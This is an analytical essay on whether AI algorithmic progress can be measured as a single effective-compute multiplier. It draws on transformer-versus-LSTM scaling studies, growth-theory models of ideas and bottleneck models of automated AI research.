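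Daron Acemoglu's 2002 model of directed technical change describes which inputs inventors choose to make more productive. When an input becomes more plentiful, more firms want inventions that use it, but its price also falls, which makes those inventions less valuable. In the model, the first effect is usually larger, so new technology shifts in favour of the more plentiful input. This could explain why new technology favoured American college graduates in the decades after their numbers rose.

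Romer's model cannot represent improvements that depend on scale, because the weight it gives a design does not change with the amount of capital. This matters little when an economist compares countries with similar amounts of capital per worker, but AI developers increased training compute about ten-millionfold in a decade. Over that range, even an advantage that grows only with the 0.05th power of compute more than doubles.

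### When one number is enough

Suppose an AI system's capability depends on a set of methods and training compute. As with designs that suit different amounts of capital, researchers can rank sets of methods on a single scale only if the ranking is the same at every amount of compute.

A constant ranking of methods across scales is still not enough for effective compute, which treats an improvement as a single multiplier on compute. Forecasters measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match it. If a method is equivalent to doubling compute in a small run and increasing it a hundredfold in a large one, it is better in both, but no single multiplier describes it.

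For example, take an invented pair of methods:

old method: C = T^0.5

new method: C = 0.1 × T^0.6

To match a run of the new method, the old one needs an amount of compute T′ with T′^0.5 = 0.1 × T^0.6. Squaring both sides gives T′ = 0.01 × T^1.2, and dividing by T gives the compute-equivalent gain:

T′/T = 0.01 × T^0.2

| Training compute, T | Capability with the old method | Capability with the new method | Compute-equivalent gain of the new method |
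|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 316 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10^10 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 10^10 | 10^11 | 100 |

For a university group with 10^5 operations, the old method matches the new method's results with a tenth of the compute. A company with 10^20 operations would need a hundred times as much compute to get the same results with the old method. Which method is better therefore depends on scale, and no single compute multiplier describes the improvement for both users.

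Even "the gain at 10^20 operations" is ambiguous, because the 10^20 could refer to either the new-method run or the old-method run. The gain of 100 in the table compares a new-method run of 10^20 operations with an old-method run of 10^22. But the new method needs about 2.2 × 10^18 operations to match an old-method run of 10^20, a gain of only 46. The two calculations would agree if the gain were constant.

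The measured gain also grows without any new ideas. If the company keeps using the new method and quadruples its compute every year, the gain over the old method rises by 32% a year (4^0.2 = 1.32). An analyst who always compares new models with the old method would report this increase as algorithmic progress.

### Replacing one component at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) tests whether real methods behave like this pair. It starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tries to find the innovations responsible.

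They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They used a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They replaced one component at a time with an older or different version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, its average error in predicting text.

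| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| Different schedules for the size of the adjustments | below 1.05 |

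None of these changes doubled efficiency. Effective compute also suggests that independent gains multiply, so that improvements worth 2 and 3 are together worth 6, but these gains did not. Multiplying the separate gains from the four components that distinguish a modern transformer from an early one gives 3.55, but the modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with all four older components. This may be because developers had adapted the rest of the modern model to its newer components, so a single old component fits badly and performs worse than it did in its original model.

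This last result depends on the estimation method. The 1.33 comes from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give a combined gain of 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

At this small scale, all the tested changes together gave a factor of 7.9, including the switch from an older type of network to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this by rough figures from other research: 2 for mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each word), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

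### Transformers and their predecessors

They looked for the missing factor in methods that save more compute at larger scale, and the main candidate was the transformer. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one piece at a time and carry a summary forward. A transformer processes all the pieces at once and compares each with the others.

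Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and modern transformers at a range of sizes up to 20 or 30 million parameters. For each type, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each amount of compute, after subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The remaining loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces it by 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a transformer.

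The difference adds up over many tenfold steps. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at a remaining loss of 2.5. Extrapolating to 2017 compute budgets gives a factor of 77.

The early transformer's exponent was 0.089, within 0.004 of the modern one's, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements made to transformers since 2017 as equally useful at every scale. That is a fair approximation, but the small difference still matters over a large range of compute. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that the gain from these improvements roughly doubles between 10^16 and 10^22 operations.

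The second change that depends on scale is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed, with a model named Chinchilla, that model size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to DeepMind's rule using the loss equation that the DeepMind team had published, without training models to compare the two rules. The calculated gain is a factor of about 1 at 10^19 operations, 3.4 at 10^22 and 46 at 10^25. OpenAI's rule was therefore nearly optimal at some of the scales its researchers could test, but wasted more compute at larger scales. It is unclear how many developers followed OpenAI's rule, so companies did not necessarily achieve the gain available from switching.

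The estimates combine as follows for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From the OpenAI rule to the DeepMind rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale | 2.6 | 12% |
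| All | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total that the reconstruction explains. The reconstruction falls short of the original estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and their share falls to 72% when measured against that estimate. Data, better ways of splitting text, many small innovations or an error in the extrapolation could account for the gap.

Earlier work had found a similar division with other methods. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separated improvements that help at every scale from those that help mainly in large training runs. They put the transformer in the second group and estimated its compute gain at 20 to 50 times, based on the training budgets in the 2017 paper that introduced it. When they trained small language models of two sizes, a combination of improvements from the first group was worth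 up to 3.5 times as much compute. Improvements from the second group made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones.

This is stronger evidence against a single index than the comparison with LSTMs. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was ahead throughout the range they used for their curves, so a researcher could still rank the two methods but not give the transformer a fixed multiplier. If a method does harm at one scale, does none at another and, as Sanderson and colleagues expect, helps at larger scales, then even its ranking depends on scale.

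### The choice of a reference model

If gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. But the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured against those, the rate of progress is zero.

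The estimate of zero progress relative to ordinary transformers assumes that mixture of experts is worth a factor of 2 at every scale. Sanderson and colleagues instead estimate a gain of about a factor of 7, and they class mixture of experts among the methods that help mainly in large training runs. If they are right, progress relative to ordinary transformers is also positive, though still different from progress relative to LSTMs.

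A defender of effective compute can use this dependence on the reference to defend the concept, by taking the early transformer as the unit instead of the LSTM. If later improvements save the same proportion of compute at every scale, A × T describes them correctly. Effective compute would then work as long as everybody uses the same basic design, and would fail only when that design changes, as it did in 2017. The nearly equal exponents of early and modern transformers support this.

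Counting only scale-independent gains, however, lowers the measured rate of progress. If the whole 2.6-fold scale-independent gain came in the six years from 2017 to 2023, efficiency rose by 17% a year. Adding the uncertain factors for data and text splitting raises this to 52%. With Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff, the returns to research, r, would be about 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, well below the threshold for a software intelligence explosion. The staff data are from later years, and the estimates leave out the switch to the DeepMind rule, everything since 2023 and all the gains from training after pretraining. Getting a high r from pretraining data requires including the gains that came from larger scale, which forecasters could not count on if hardware stayed fixed.

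The same question affects forecasts about who will have capable AI. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask whether developers with a small, fixed budget can keep up with companies that spend more every year. They assume that both groups get the same yearly gain from better algorithms and differ only in spending. On measures with an upper limit, such as a test score, the small developers eventually catch up.

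But if new methods mostly suit large runs, small developers are like Basu and Weil's poor countries, free to copy methods that are of little use to them. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the work on LSTMs and transformers as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. (The paper's current version gives 2.1 for the frontier.) Over ten years, the difference between 1.5 and 2.5 would multiply the leaders' advantage by 165. Small developers would still approach the upper limit of a test, but later. They would never reach it if their methods stopped improving and their hardware got no cheaper.

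### How far the extrapolation reaches

The experiments went up to roughly 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the fitted curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much a small error in the difference between the two exponents would change the total gain. If the difference is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still pass through the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 instead of 3,360. Without that constraint, the range is 17 to 2.16 million, but the curves then no longer fit the losses they measured, so the narrower range is more sensible.

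The upper end of that range exceeds the original estimate of 22,000, which would leave none of the gain unexplained. At the lower end, a factor of 45 remains unexplained, though the two scale-dependent changes still account for about 85% of the gain that the reconstruction explains.

The comparison is also uncertain because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for optimisers. Researchers long thought that SGD was unsuitable for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it nearly as good as AdamW. Data could change the exponents too, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it.

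These doubts concern the size of the gain in large runs. It is better established that the gain changes with scale, because it rose from 7.9 to 29 on the fitted curves between two levels of loss near the range of the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues go further and say the evidence is conclusive that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. This seems about right for the direction of the effect, at least for the move to transformers, but the size of the gain at 10^22 operations remains uncertain because nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute.

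### Slopes and intercepts

Published estimates of algorithmic progress usually rule out scale dependence by assumption. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability to its training compute by a straight line:

capability = k × log(T) + b

The slope, k, measures how much capability rises with compute, and the intercept, b, measures the quality of the algorithms. In this model, progress is a rise in b with k unchanged. A rise of Δb reduces the compute needed by the same factor, exp(Δb/k), at every level of capability. With the central values, a yearly rise of 0.297 and a slope of 0.168, the factor is about 6 per year.

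If a new method changes the slope, the factor depends on the scale at which one measures it. In the invented pair above, the new method's line on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.6 instead of 0.5 and a lower intercept, so the two lines cross.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but say they have too little data to check. They estimated the slope from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. If two methods break even at some amount of compute, then at 10,000 times that amount the steeper one has a gain of 2.8 if the slopes are 0.18 and 0.20, and about 460 if they are 0.12 and 0.20. The data are therefore too sparse to show whether scale makes a small difference or a very large one. The newest family also has the lowest slope, which is the opposite of what one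 would expect if newer methods favoured large scale, though Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that estimate.

*GATE* lists scale dependence among the things its effective compute leaves out. The list has several other entries:

- A new architecture might make new tasks possible while saving little compute on tasks that AI could already do.
- Some steps of a computation have to wait for others. Delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations, however many chips a company buys.
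- Training needs data as well as compute, and data may be scarce, expensive or poor, especially for tasks that require physical experiments.

Epoch AI concludes that AI could reach important levels of automation earlier or later than the model predicts. The entry on waiting steps also describes a kind of scale dependence, which works against large runs. A method that reduces the number of sequential steps might not help at all today but help a great deal at 10^30 operations.

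### Algorithms that wait for compute

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show what bias towards large scale could do to a software intelligence explosion. In place of C = A × T, they write

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Above that, a developer has algorithms that are too good for the available compute. With training compute fixed at 100, the two models give:

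| Algorithms, A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The first tenfold improvement in algorithms raises capability tenfold in both models. The second has no effect in the extreme model, because capability cannot exceed T², or 10,000. If compute then rises to 1,000, capability rises a hundredfold to a million, because the developer can now use the better algorithms.

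An analyst who assumes C = A × T would misread this history. Dividing C by T gives a measured A of 100 before compute rises and 1,000 afterwards, although the true A was 1,000 throughout. Once the algorithms are good enough, the measured A equals T, so it grows as fast as compute even if researchers have stopped finding improvements.

The model also invalidates a shortcut that forecasters use, which is to estimate the effect of better algorithms from scaling laws for compute. The shortcut works if capability depends only on A × T, because a one percent rise in A then has the same effect as a one percent rise in T, which scaling laws already measure. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this equality to estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the extreme model with A above T, the elasticity of capability is 2 with respect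 to compute and 0 with respect to algorithms. Someone who measured the elasticity of 2 from a scaling law and applied it to algorithms would predict rapid progress when better algorithms would produce none.

The truth is presumably less extreme, but even partial dependence on scale would change the test for self-sustaining acceleration. If better algorithms with fixed compute add only half as many points as the shortcut implies, the threshold roughly doubles, from 15% higher research productivity per point to about 30%, further above the estimated 9%.

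### What happens if compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues offer a second explanation for the same evidence. Researchers may have developed methods for large training runs because they knew compute was growing. A company that expects ten times as much compute in two years has little reason to perfect small runs. If compute had stayed scarce, nobody could have tested a method that works only in huge runs, or gained anything by inventing it. This is Acemoglu's directed technical change, with compute as the input that became plentiful. If compute stopped growing, or if a company asked AI systems to improve themselves on fixed hardware, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do.

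The two explanations fit the past equally well but imply different futures.

| If training compute stops growing | Good methods tend to need scale | Researchers chose to work on scale |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Progress slows | Progress slows |
| After some years | Progress stays slow | Progress recovers as researchers turn to methods for fixed compute |
| Many more AI researchers | Find methods that nobody can use yet | Raise capability |
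| If compute later grows again | Capability jumps as old discoveries become useful | The jump is smaller |

The way to tell them apart is to check whether efficiency at a fixed scale later rises faster than it did while compute was growing; the slowdown at the start does not help. The jump in the last row also depends on researchers being able to recognise a good large-scale method without a large run. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that they can, because such a method may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a limit on compute would slow the discovery of these methods as well as their use.

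Past inventions give some support to each side. The transformer's design lets many chips work on a text at once, which suits developers who expect to have more chips. But the models in the 2017 paper were trained with only about 10^18 to 10^19 operations, to translate sentences. Its inventors could hardly have been aiming at the training runs of 2023, which were more than a thousand times larger than the run for the smaller of those models. The field may have tried many designs and kept the ones that continued to improve with scale, which is also a form of direction, though through selection rather than planning.

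Cunningham and colleagues describe more direct evidence from an experiment by the research organisation METR on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The researchers interviewed contributors and estimated that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 70 such gains and cost about $175,000. Contributors were evidently still finding ways to improve small runs, which favours the second explanation. But some of the gains may come from making code run faster without reducing the number of operations, and those would not count as algorithmic efficiency.

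AI agents did worse than people over the longer run. They found the first improvements cheaply, then roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. If that pattern held for better systems, automated researchers on fixed hardware would soon run out of improvements they could find, even if human researchers could have found more.

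## Whether the level of technology determines what can be found next

The growth equation for ideas predicts progress from research effort and the technology level A, regardless of which ideas make up A. It therefore implies that two AI companies with equally efficient software and equal research effort will progress at the same rate, even if one has spent years tuning an old design and the other has just switched to a new design that nobody has tuned. A weighted count of designs can replace the full list when modeling production, but this is harder to justify for research, because what people can discover next may depend on exactly what they already know.

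### Ideas as combinations of ideas

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to the work of an agricultural station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing old ones. New ideas come from combining existing ideas, and they can then become the parents of further ideas. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set out the mechanism in equations. If A is the number of ideas, there are

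A(A−1)/2

possible pairs. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and an eleventh idea adds 10 more. With 100 ideas there are 4,950 pairs, and the next idea adds 100.

If the supply of pairs were the only limit, knowledge would grow faster than exponentially. But most pairs are useless until someone works on them, and the chance that a pair yields a useful idea depends on how much money researchers spend on it. Suppose spending x on a pair gives a chance of success of x/(1+x), and researchers divide their budget equally among the new pairs. A useful idea then costs about 1.12 units when there are 10 ideas and 1.01 when there are 100. The cost never falls below 1, so having more pairs hardly helps once they are plentiful. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to process potential ideas rather than to think of them.

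In the growth equation, a constant cost per idea means λ = 1 and β = 1, with research effort measured in money. Weitzman assumes that society spends a fixed share of its output on research. Output rises with A, so research spending does too, and growth can continue at a steady rate. An AI company whose research effort rises in proportion to A is in the same borderline case when r is exactly 1.

Weitzman's model is consistent with using a single number for the level of technology, because any two ideas in it can be paired, so the number of ideas determines the number of pairs. A single number is not enough when some ideas don't fit together. Six ideas that all fit together make 15 pairs, but if they are split evenly between two fields and fit only with ideas in the same field, they make 6. AI research has such barriers. For example, a better way for an LSTM to carry forward its summary of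 a text is of little use in a transformer, which has no such summary.

Combinations do seem to matter in practice. Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades, and that inventors still use more than 80% of technologies ever developed. These figures show that old ideas stay useful, but they don't show that the number of old ideas is a bad predictor of new ones.

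### The shape of what people know

*Knowledge as a Set in Idea Space* (Olsson, 2000) represents each idea as a point in a multidimensional space, and knowledge as the region that the known points fill. Routine research produces ideas that lie on a straight line between two known ones, so it can fill gaps and notches in the region. Once the region is convex, meaning that it contains every straight line between its points, routine research can produce nothing new, and progress stops until a paradigm shift adds something outside the region.

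For example, suppose that two societies have the same amount of knowledge, represented in each case by three unit squares on a plane. In one society, the squares lie in a row, so the region is already convex and routine research can't add to it. In the other, the squares form an L, and researchers can fill in the notch, a triangle with an area of one half, by routine research. This would increase the society's knowledge by a sixth.

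By contrast, a single discovery far outside the region adds almost nothing to the amount of knowledge, but it makes it possible to find what lies between. In the growth equation, progress can speed up only if effort or A changes, or if a forecaster adjusts the constant δ after the fact.

Olsson and Frey (2001) argue that combining ideas costs more the further apart they are, so firms profit most from combining close ones. In *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?*, Olsson adds that radical innovation is profitable only when routine innovation has nearly exhausted existing opportunities. The same technology level A could therefore occur at the start of a boom or at the end of one.

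Olsson (2005), *Technological Opportunity and Growth*, adds a second stock alongside the technology level: technological opportunity, which people can exhaust in the short run and renew in the long run. Routine innovation uses it up, while radical innovations and accidental discoveries replenish it. A forecaster would then need to know both how much people have found and how much is left to find close to what they already know.

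The geometry is a metaphor, since nobody knows the coordinates of an idea. Caminati (2003), in *Knowledge Growth, Complexity and the Returns to R&D*, objects that it also does not explain why some ideas are compatible and others are not. He prefers the biologist Stuart Kauffman's model of evolution, in which a design is a list of yes-or-no choices and the contribution of each choice depends on some of the others. The table gives invented scores for a design with two choices.

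| | Old optimiser | New optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 5 | 3 |
| New network | 3 | 8 |

If a team starts with both old components and changes one at a time, its score will fall from 5 to 3, whichever one it changes. It will probably keep the old design and never find the combination that scores 8. Another team might also score 5 but have a design it could improve by changing a single component, so the score alone does not distinguish the two teams.

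In Kauffman's simulations, designs had more such dead ends when each choice depended on more of the others. With very many dependencies, the dead ends were on average hardly better than a design picked at random. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by dividing a design into modules that they can improve separately. Caminati concludes that the returns to research follow no law over long stretches of history. Even if he is right, a constant β could be a fair approximation for a decade of AI research, as long as the structure of the designs does not change much.

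### Knowing how and knowing why

In *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2002) makes a different distinction, between propositional knowledge (beliefs about how nature behaves) and prescriptive knowledge (instructions for doing things). Each technique has an epistemic base, the propositional knowledge that supports it. The base may be wide, or as narrow as the fact that the technique works. It doesn't have to be true, since people have used techniques based on Ptolemaic astronomy with some success.

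Two foundries might make equally good steel at the same cost, and so have the same productivity and the same A. But the workers in one might know only that their recipe works, while those in the other also know what carbon does to iron. If the ore changes or a customer wants a harder steel, the second foundry can work out what to adjust, while the first has to use trial and error. Mokyr argues that people have trouble improving or adapting techniques when they know little about why they work, so progress in those techniques soon stops. He thinks this is why growth spurts before 1800 always faded.

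Under the growth equation, growth before 1800 could also have been slow because very few people did research and their number rose slowly. Mokyr's evidence is therefore not decisive, though a shortage of researchers does not by itself explain why a particular technique improved for a while and then stopped.

Many methods for training AI systems probably have narrow bases, since developers adopt a method when it lowers the loss in their tests, often before anybody can explain why it works. Automated researchers could run many more such tests. If they kept whatever worked without learning why, A might rise quickly at first and then stall. The AI agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment leveled off after finding the first improvements, which fits this account but also fits the simpler explanation that the agents were less able than people to find the harder improvements.

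Adding Mokyr's distinction to a growth model is difficult. Attar (2021), in *Technology, Growth Theory, and the First Industrial Revolution*, considers Mokyr's theory possibly the best available to growth theorists who want to examine what makes up the single productivity term in many models of long-run growth. But each kind of knowledge added gives the model another stock to track, and Attar calls such stocks extremely difficult to measure, especially for the past. An AI company could at least test how wide the base is by asking its researchers to predict how well a method will work in an unfamiliar setting and then checking the predictions.

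### How search models derive a single number

The best reply to these objections comes from models that derive A from a description of research. Samuel Kortum published one in 1997, and *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gives a simple version. In this version, each research attempt draws a random number, which is the productivity of a new technique. People use only the best technique found so far, so A is the highest number drawn.

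Suppose that the numbers follow a Pareto distribution with index θ, so that the chance of drawing a number above x is

x^(−θ)

for x above 1. Large numbers are rare, and a higher θ makes them rarer. After N draws, the best is typically near the level that one draw in N exceeds. Setting A^(−θ) equal to 1/N gives

A ≈ N^(1/θ)

If one unit of research effort makes one draw a year, N rises by E a year. Differentiating the formula for A and replacing N by A^θ gives

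dA/dt = (1/θ) × E × A^(1−θ)

This is the growth equation with λ = 1 and β = θ. If θ is 2, A is about 10 after 100 draws, 20 after 400 and 40 after 1,600, so each doubling takes three times as many new draws as all the draws before it.

In this model, A contains everything about past research that matters for the future. The next draw beats the record with probability A^(−θ), whichever technique holds the record, so winning draws become rarer as A rises. With θ = 2, a winning draw is on average twice as good as the old record, whether that was 10 or 1,000. The model therefore gives a reason for the assumption in Aghion and Howitt's quality model that every innovation is the same percentage improvement.

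The derivation makes forecasts of a software intelligence explosion harder to defend. If research effort is proportional to A, progress accelerates only if θ is below 1, and a Pareto distribution with an index that low has an infinite mean. At Forethought's median r of 1.2, which corresponds to θ = 0.83, about 15% of improvements would beat the previous best by a factor of ten or more. AI research does not look like this. Gundlach and colleagues found no single component of a transformer that doubled its efficiency, and the developers of Stockfish have made many small changes.

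AI researchers modify the current system rather than replacing all of it with every discovery, and many small gains add up. But discoveries are then no longer independent draws, and that independence was the reason only the level of technology, A, mattered.

### Many recipes with thin tails

Jones's own model allows for small improvements. In it, an idea is a recipe that uses some of the available ingredients. Each ingredient can be included or left out, so M ingredients make 2^M recipes. Most of them may be terrible, but people need only the best one, and the number of recipes rises so fast as ingredients are added that growth can continue even if very good ones are rare.

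For example, suppose that the chance of a recipe being better than x is e^(−x), an exponential distribution. Very high values are much rarer than in a Pareto distribution. The best of N recipes is then about log N, using the natural logarithm. If N merely doubled at regular intervals, A would rise by the same amount each time and its growth rate would fall towards zero. But if N is 2^M, then

A ≈ log(2^M) = 0.69 × M

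so A is proportional to the number of ingredients, and doubling that number doubles A.

The result depends on the tail of the distribution, which describes how rare the very best recipes are. The table gives the approximate value of the best recipe for three distributions. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, has an even thinner tail than the exponential.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Best, Pareto with θ = 2 | Best, exponential | Best, Gompertz |
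|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 1,024 | 13.9 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1.0 million | 27.7 | 3.4 |

If the number of ingredients doubles at regular intervals, A also doubles in the exponential case. In the Gompertz case it rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling, and in the Pareto case its growth explodes. Jones shows that steady growth requires a tail from an intermediate class, which includes the exponential and the normal distribution. The lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of a recipe's value has a normal distribution) already has too thick a tail, so the growth rate of A keeps rising. The growth equation with a constant β is therefore correct only for some distributions. Researchers can't easily check which distribution they face, because the part that matters consists of recipes better than any they have found.

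Jones has one piece of evidence for his version. Kortum's model implies that steady growth needs only a constant flow of valuable ideas, say 40,000 a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, since each is a large improvement. With thin tails, the improvements are small, so steady growth needs a rising flow. The yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially. This supports the combination model, although companies and universities may also have become more inclined to patent and publish.

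The model still assumes part of what it is supposed to explain. Jones uses the familiar growth equation for the number of ingredients:

dM/dt = δ E^λ M^(1−β)

In the exponential case, A also follows this equation because it is proportional to M, which is itself a single number. The assumption about research is also demanding. Adding a forty-first ingredient means finding out how good another 1.1 trillion recipes are, and in the model this takes roughly the same effort as adding the fortieth, which brought half as many new recipes.

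Jones considers the objection that people discover things in a certain order, since nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor. He answers that new ideas can be ingredients of later ones, so the order is already implicit in the model. That seems right but incomplete, because the ingredients in the equation are interchangeable. Any forty ingredients give the same technology level A and the same prospects for further discovery, but an inventor with forty ingredients and no semiconductor still cannot build a smartphone.

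The recipes are also independent draws, so a small change to an excellent recipe is no more likely to be good than a recipe picked at random. In Kauffman's model, this is the extreme case in which every choice depends on all the others. AI developers usually start from the best existing system and change a few things, so they clearly expect small changes to a good system to work better than random picks. Search models therefore show conditions under which a single number is enough, but AI research doesn't obviously meet them.

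### Which method is the best so far

Identifying the best technique found so far requires a single measure of quality, and economists can often use cost. Jones's model contains many products, each with its own best recipe, and combines them according to what they contribute to output.

One method of training AI systems may need less compute for training, another may produce a system that needs less compute to run, and a third may work better with little data. Suppose method X uses 100 units of compute to train a system and 1 unit for each task the system does, while method Y uses 40 for training and 2 for each task. Y uses less compute in total until the system has done 60 tasks, after which X uses less. The ranking of some methods also reverses when training runs become larger.

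A company that knows how it will use its systems can rank methods by total cost, as a factory can, but the ranking may change when the use changes. If the company decides to run millions of automated researchers, the cost of each task becomes more important than the cost of training. It should then search its old experiments again, since a method it once rejected may now be the best.

To prepare for such a change, the company has to keep every method that no other method beats on all counts. If it has tried 1,000 methods with two merits that are unrelated to each other, an average of 7 or 8 will be unbeaten. The method with the record for training efficiency is only one of these, and the others' quality can't be inferred from that record by itself. Forecasting automated research from the history of training efficiency requires assuming that the records for different merits rise together.

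### An algorithm with two parts

Cunningham and colleagues have a simple model in which the same A can lead to very different futures. Suppose that developing an AI system takes two steps, for example generating training text with an existing model and then training a new model on it. Let A1 and A2 be the efficiencies of the two steps. The compute each step needs is one divided by its efficiency, and the total is the sum:

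1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI systems can improve only the second step, so A1 stays fixed. Now compare two companies.

| | Balanced company | Lopsided company |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| A2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Compute for the first step | 1 | 1.82 |
| Compute for the second step | 1 | 0.18 |
| Total compute | 2 | 2 |
| Overall efficiency, A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Highest A that AI can reach | 1 | 0.55 |

Both companies have an A of 0.5, so a forecaster using the growth equation would predict the same progress for both. But if AI made the second step free, the balanced company could at most double its efficiency, while the lopsided one could gain at most 10%. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program can speed up when only part of it gets faster.

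A one percent improvement in A2 raises A by A/A2 percent, which is also the second step's share of total compute. This share is 50% in the balanced company and 9% in the lopsided one. It falls as AI improves the second step, which weakens the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of self-sustaining acceleration that ends when the unimproved step becomes the bottleneck.

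This numerical example of a spurt applies Chan and colleagues' values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 to the second step. It assumes, as their example does, that research effort is proportional to overall efficiency. It also assumes that the first step starts out 100 times as efficient as the second. The last two columns give the growth rate of A relative to its initial rate. One shows the actual rate in the two-part model, and the other shows the rate a forecaster would predict from A alone.

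| A2 | A | Second step's share of compute | Actual growth rate of A | Growth rate predicted from A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 96% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 13.8 | 86% | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 39 | 61% | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 256 | 72 | 28% | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| 1,024 | 91 | 9% | 0.05 | 5.8 |

The forecast is accurate at first, because nearly all the compute goes to the step that AI can improve. Growth peaks when that step's share of compute has fallen to about 84%. By the time A is 72, the forecaster expects progress to be more than five times as fast as at the start, but it is less than half as fast as at the start. A can never exceed 100. The forecaster would have had little warning from the early data, since the two columns differ by only 6% after A has nearly quadrupled.

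### Parts that are close to their limits

A spurt can also end because a part reaches its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already use 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, better ones can at most double efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may keep improving at that scale.

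Ceilings matter even when neither step is a bottleneck for the other. Suppose overall efficiency is kernel efficiency multiplied by the efficiency of the network design. One company has kernels at 50% of their maximum efficiency and a design worth 2, and another has kernels at 90% and a design worth 1.11, so both have an A of 1. AI systems that can improve only kernels could double overall efficiency at the first company but raise it by only 11% at the second.

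*GATE* sets a single ceiling for all software. If each part of software had its own ceiling, progress could slow sharply while software as a whole was still far below its limit, because the parts with room to improve might be ones that AI can't yet help with.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it is cheap to check whether a change works, as in making models cheaper to run, and contrast this with designing new architectures, which is expensive to test. Some easily checked tasks, such as speeding up kernels, also have limited room for improvement. If that is common, progress in the first years of automated research could be a poor guide to later progress. AI may also learn to help with the harder parts, which would be enough to restart the acceleration in the two-part model.

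### When the parts improve in step

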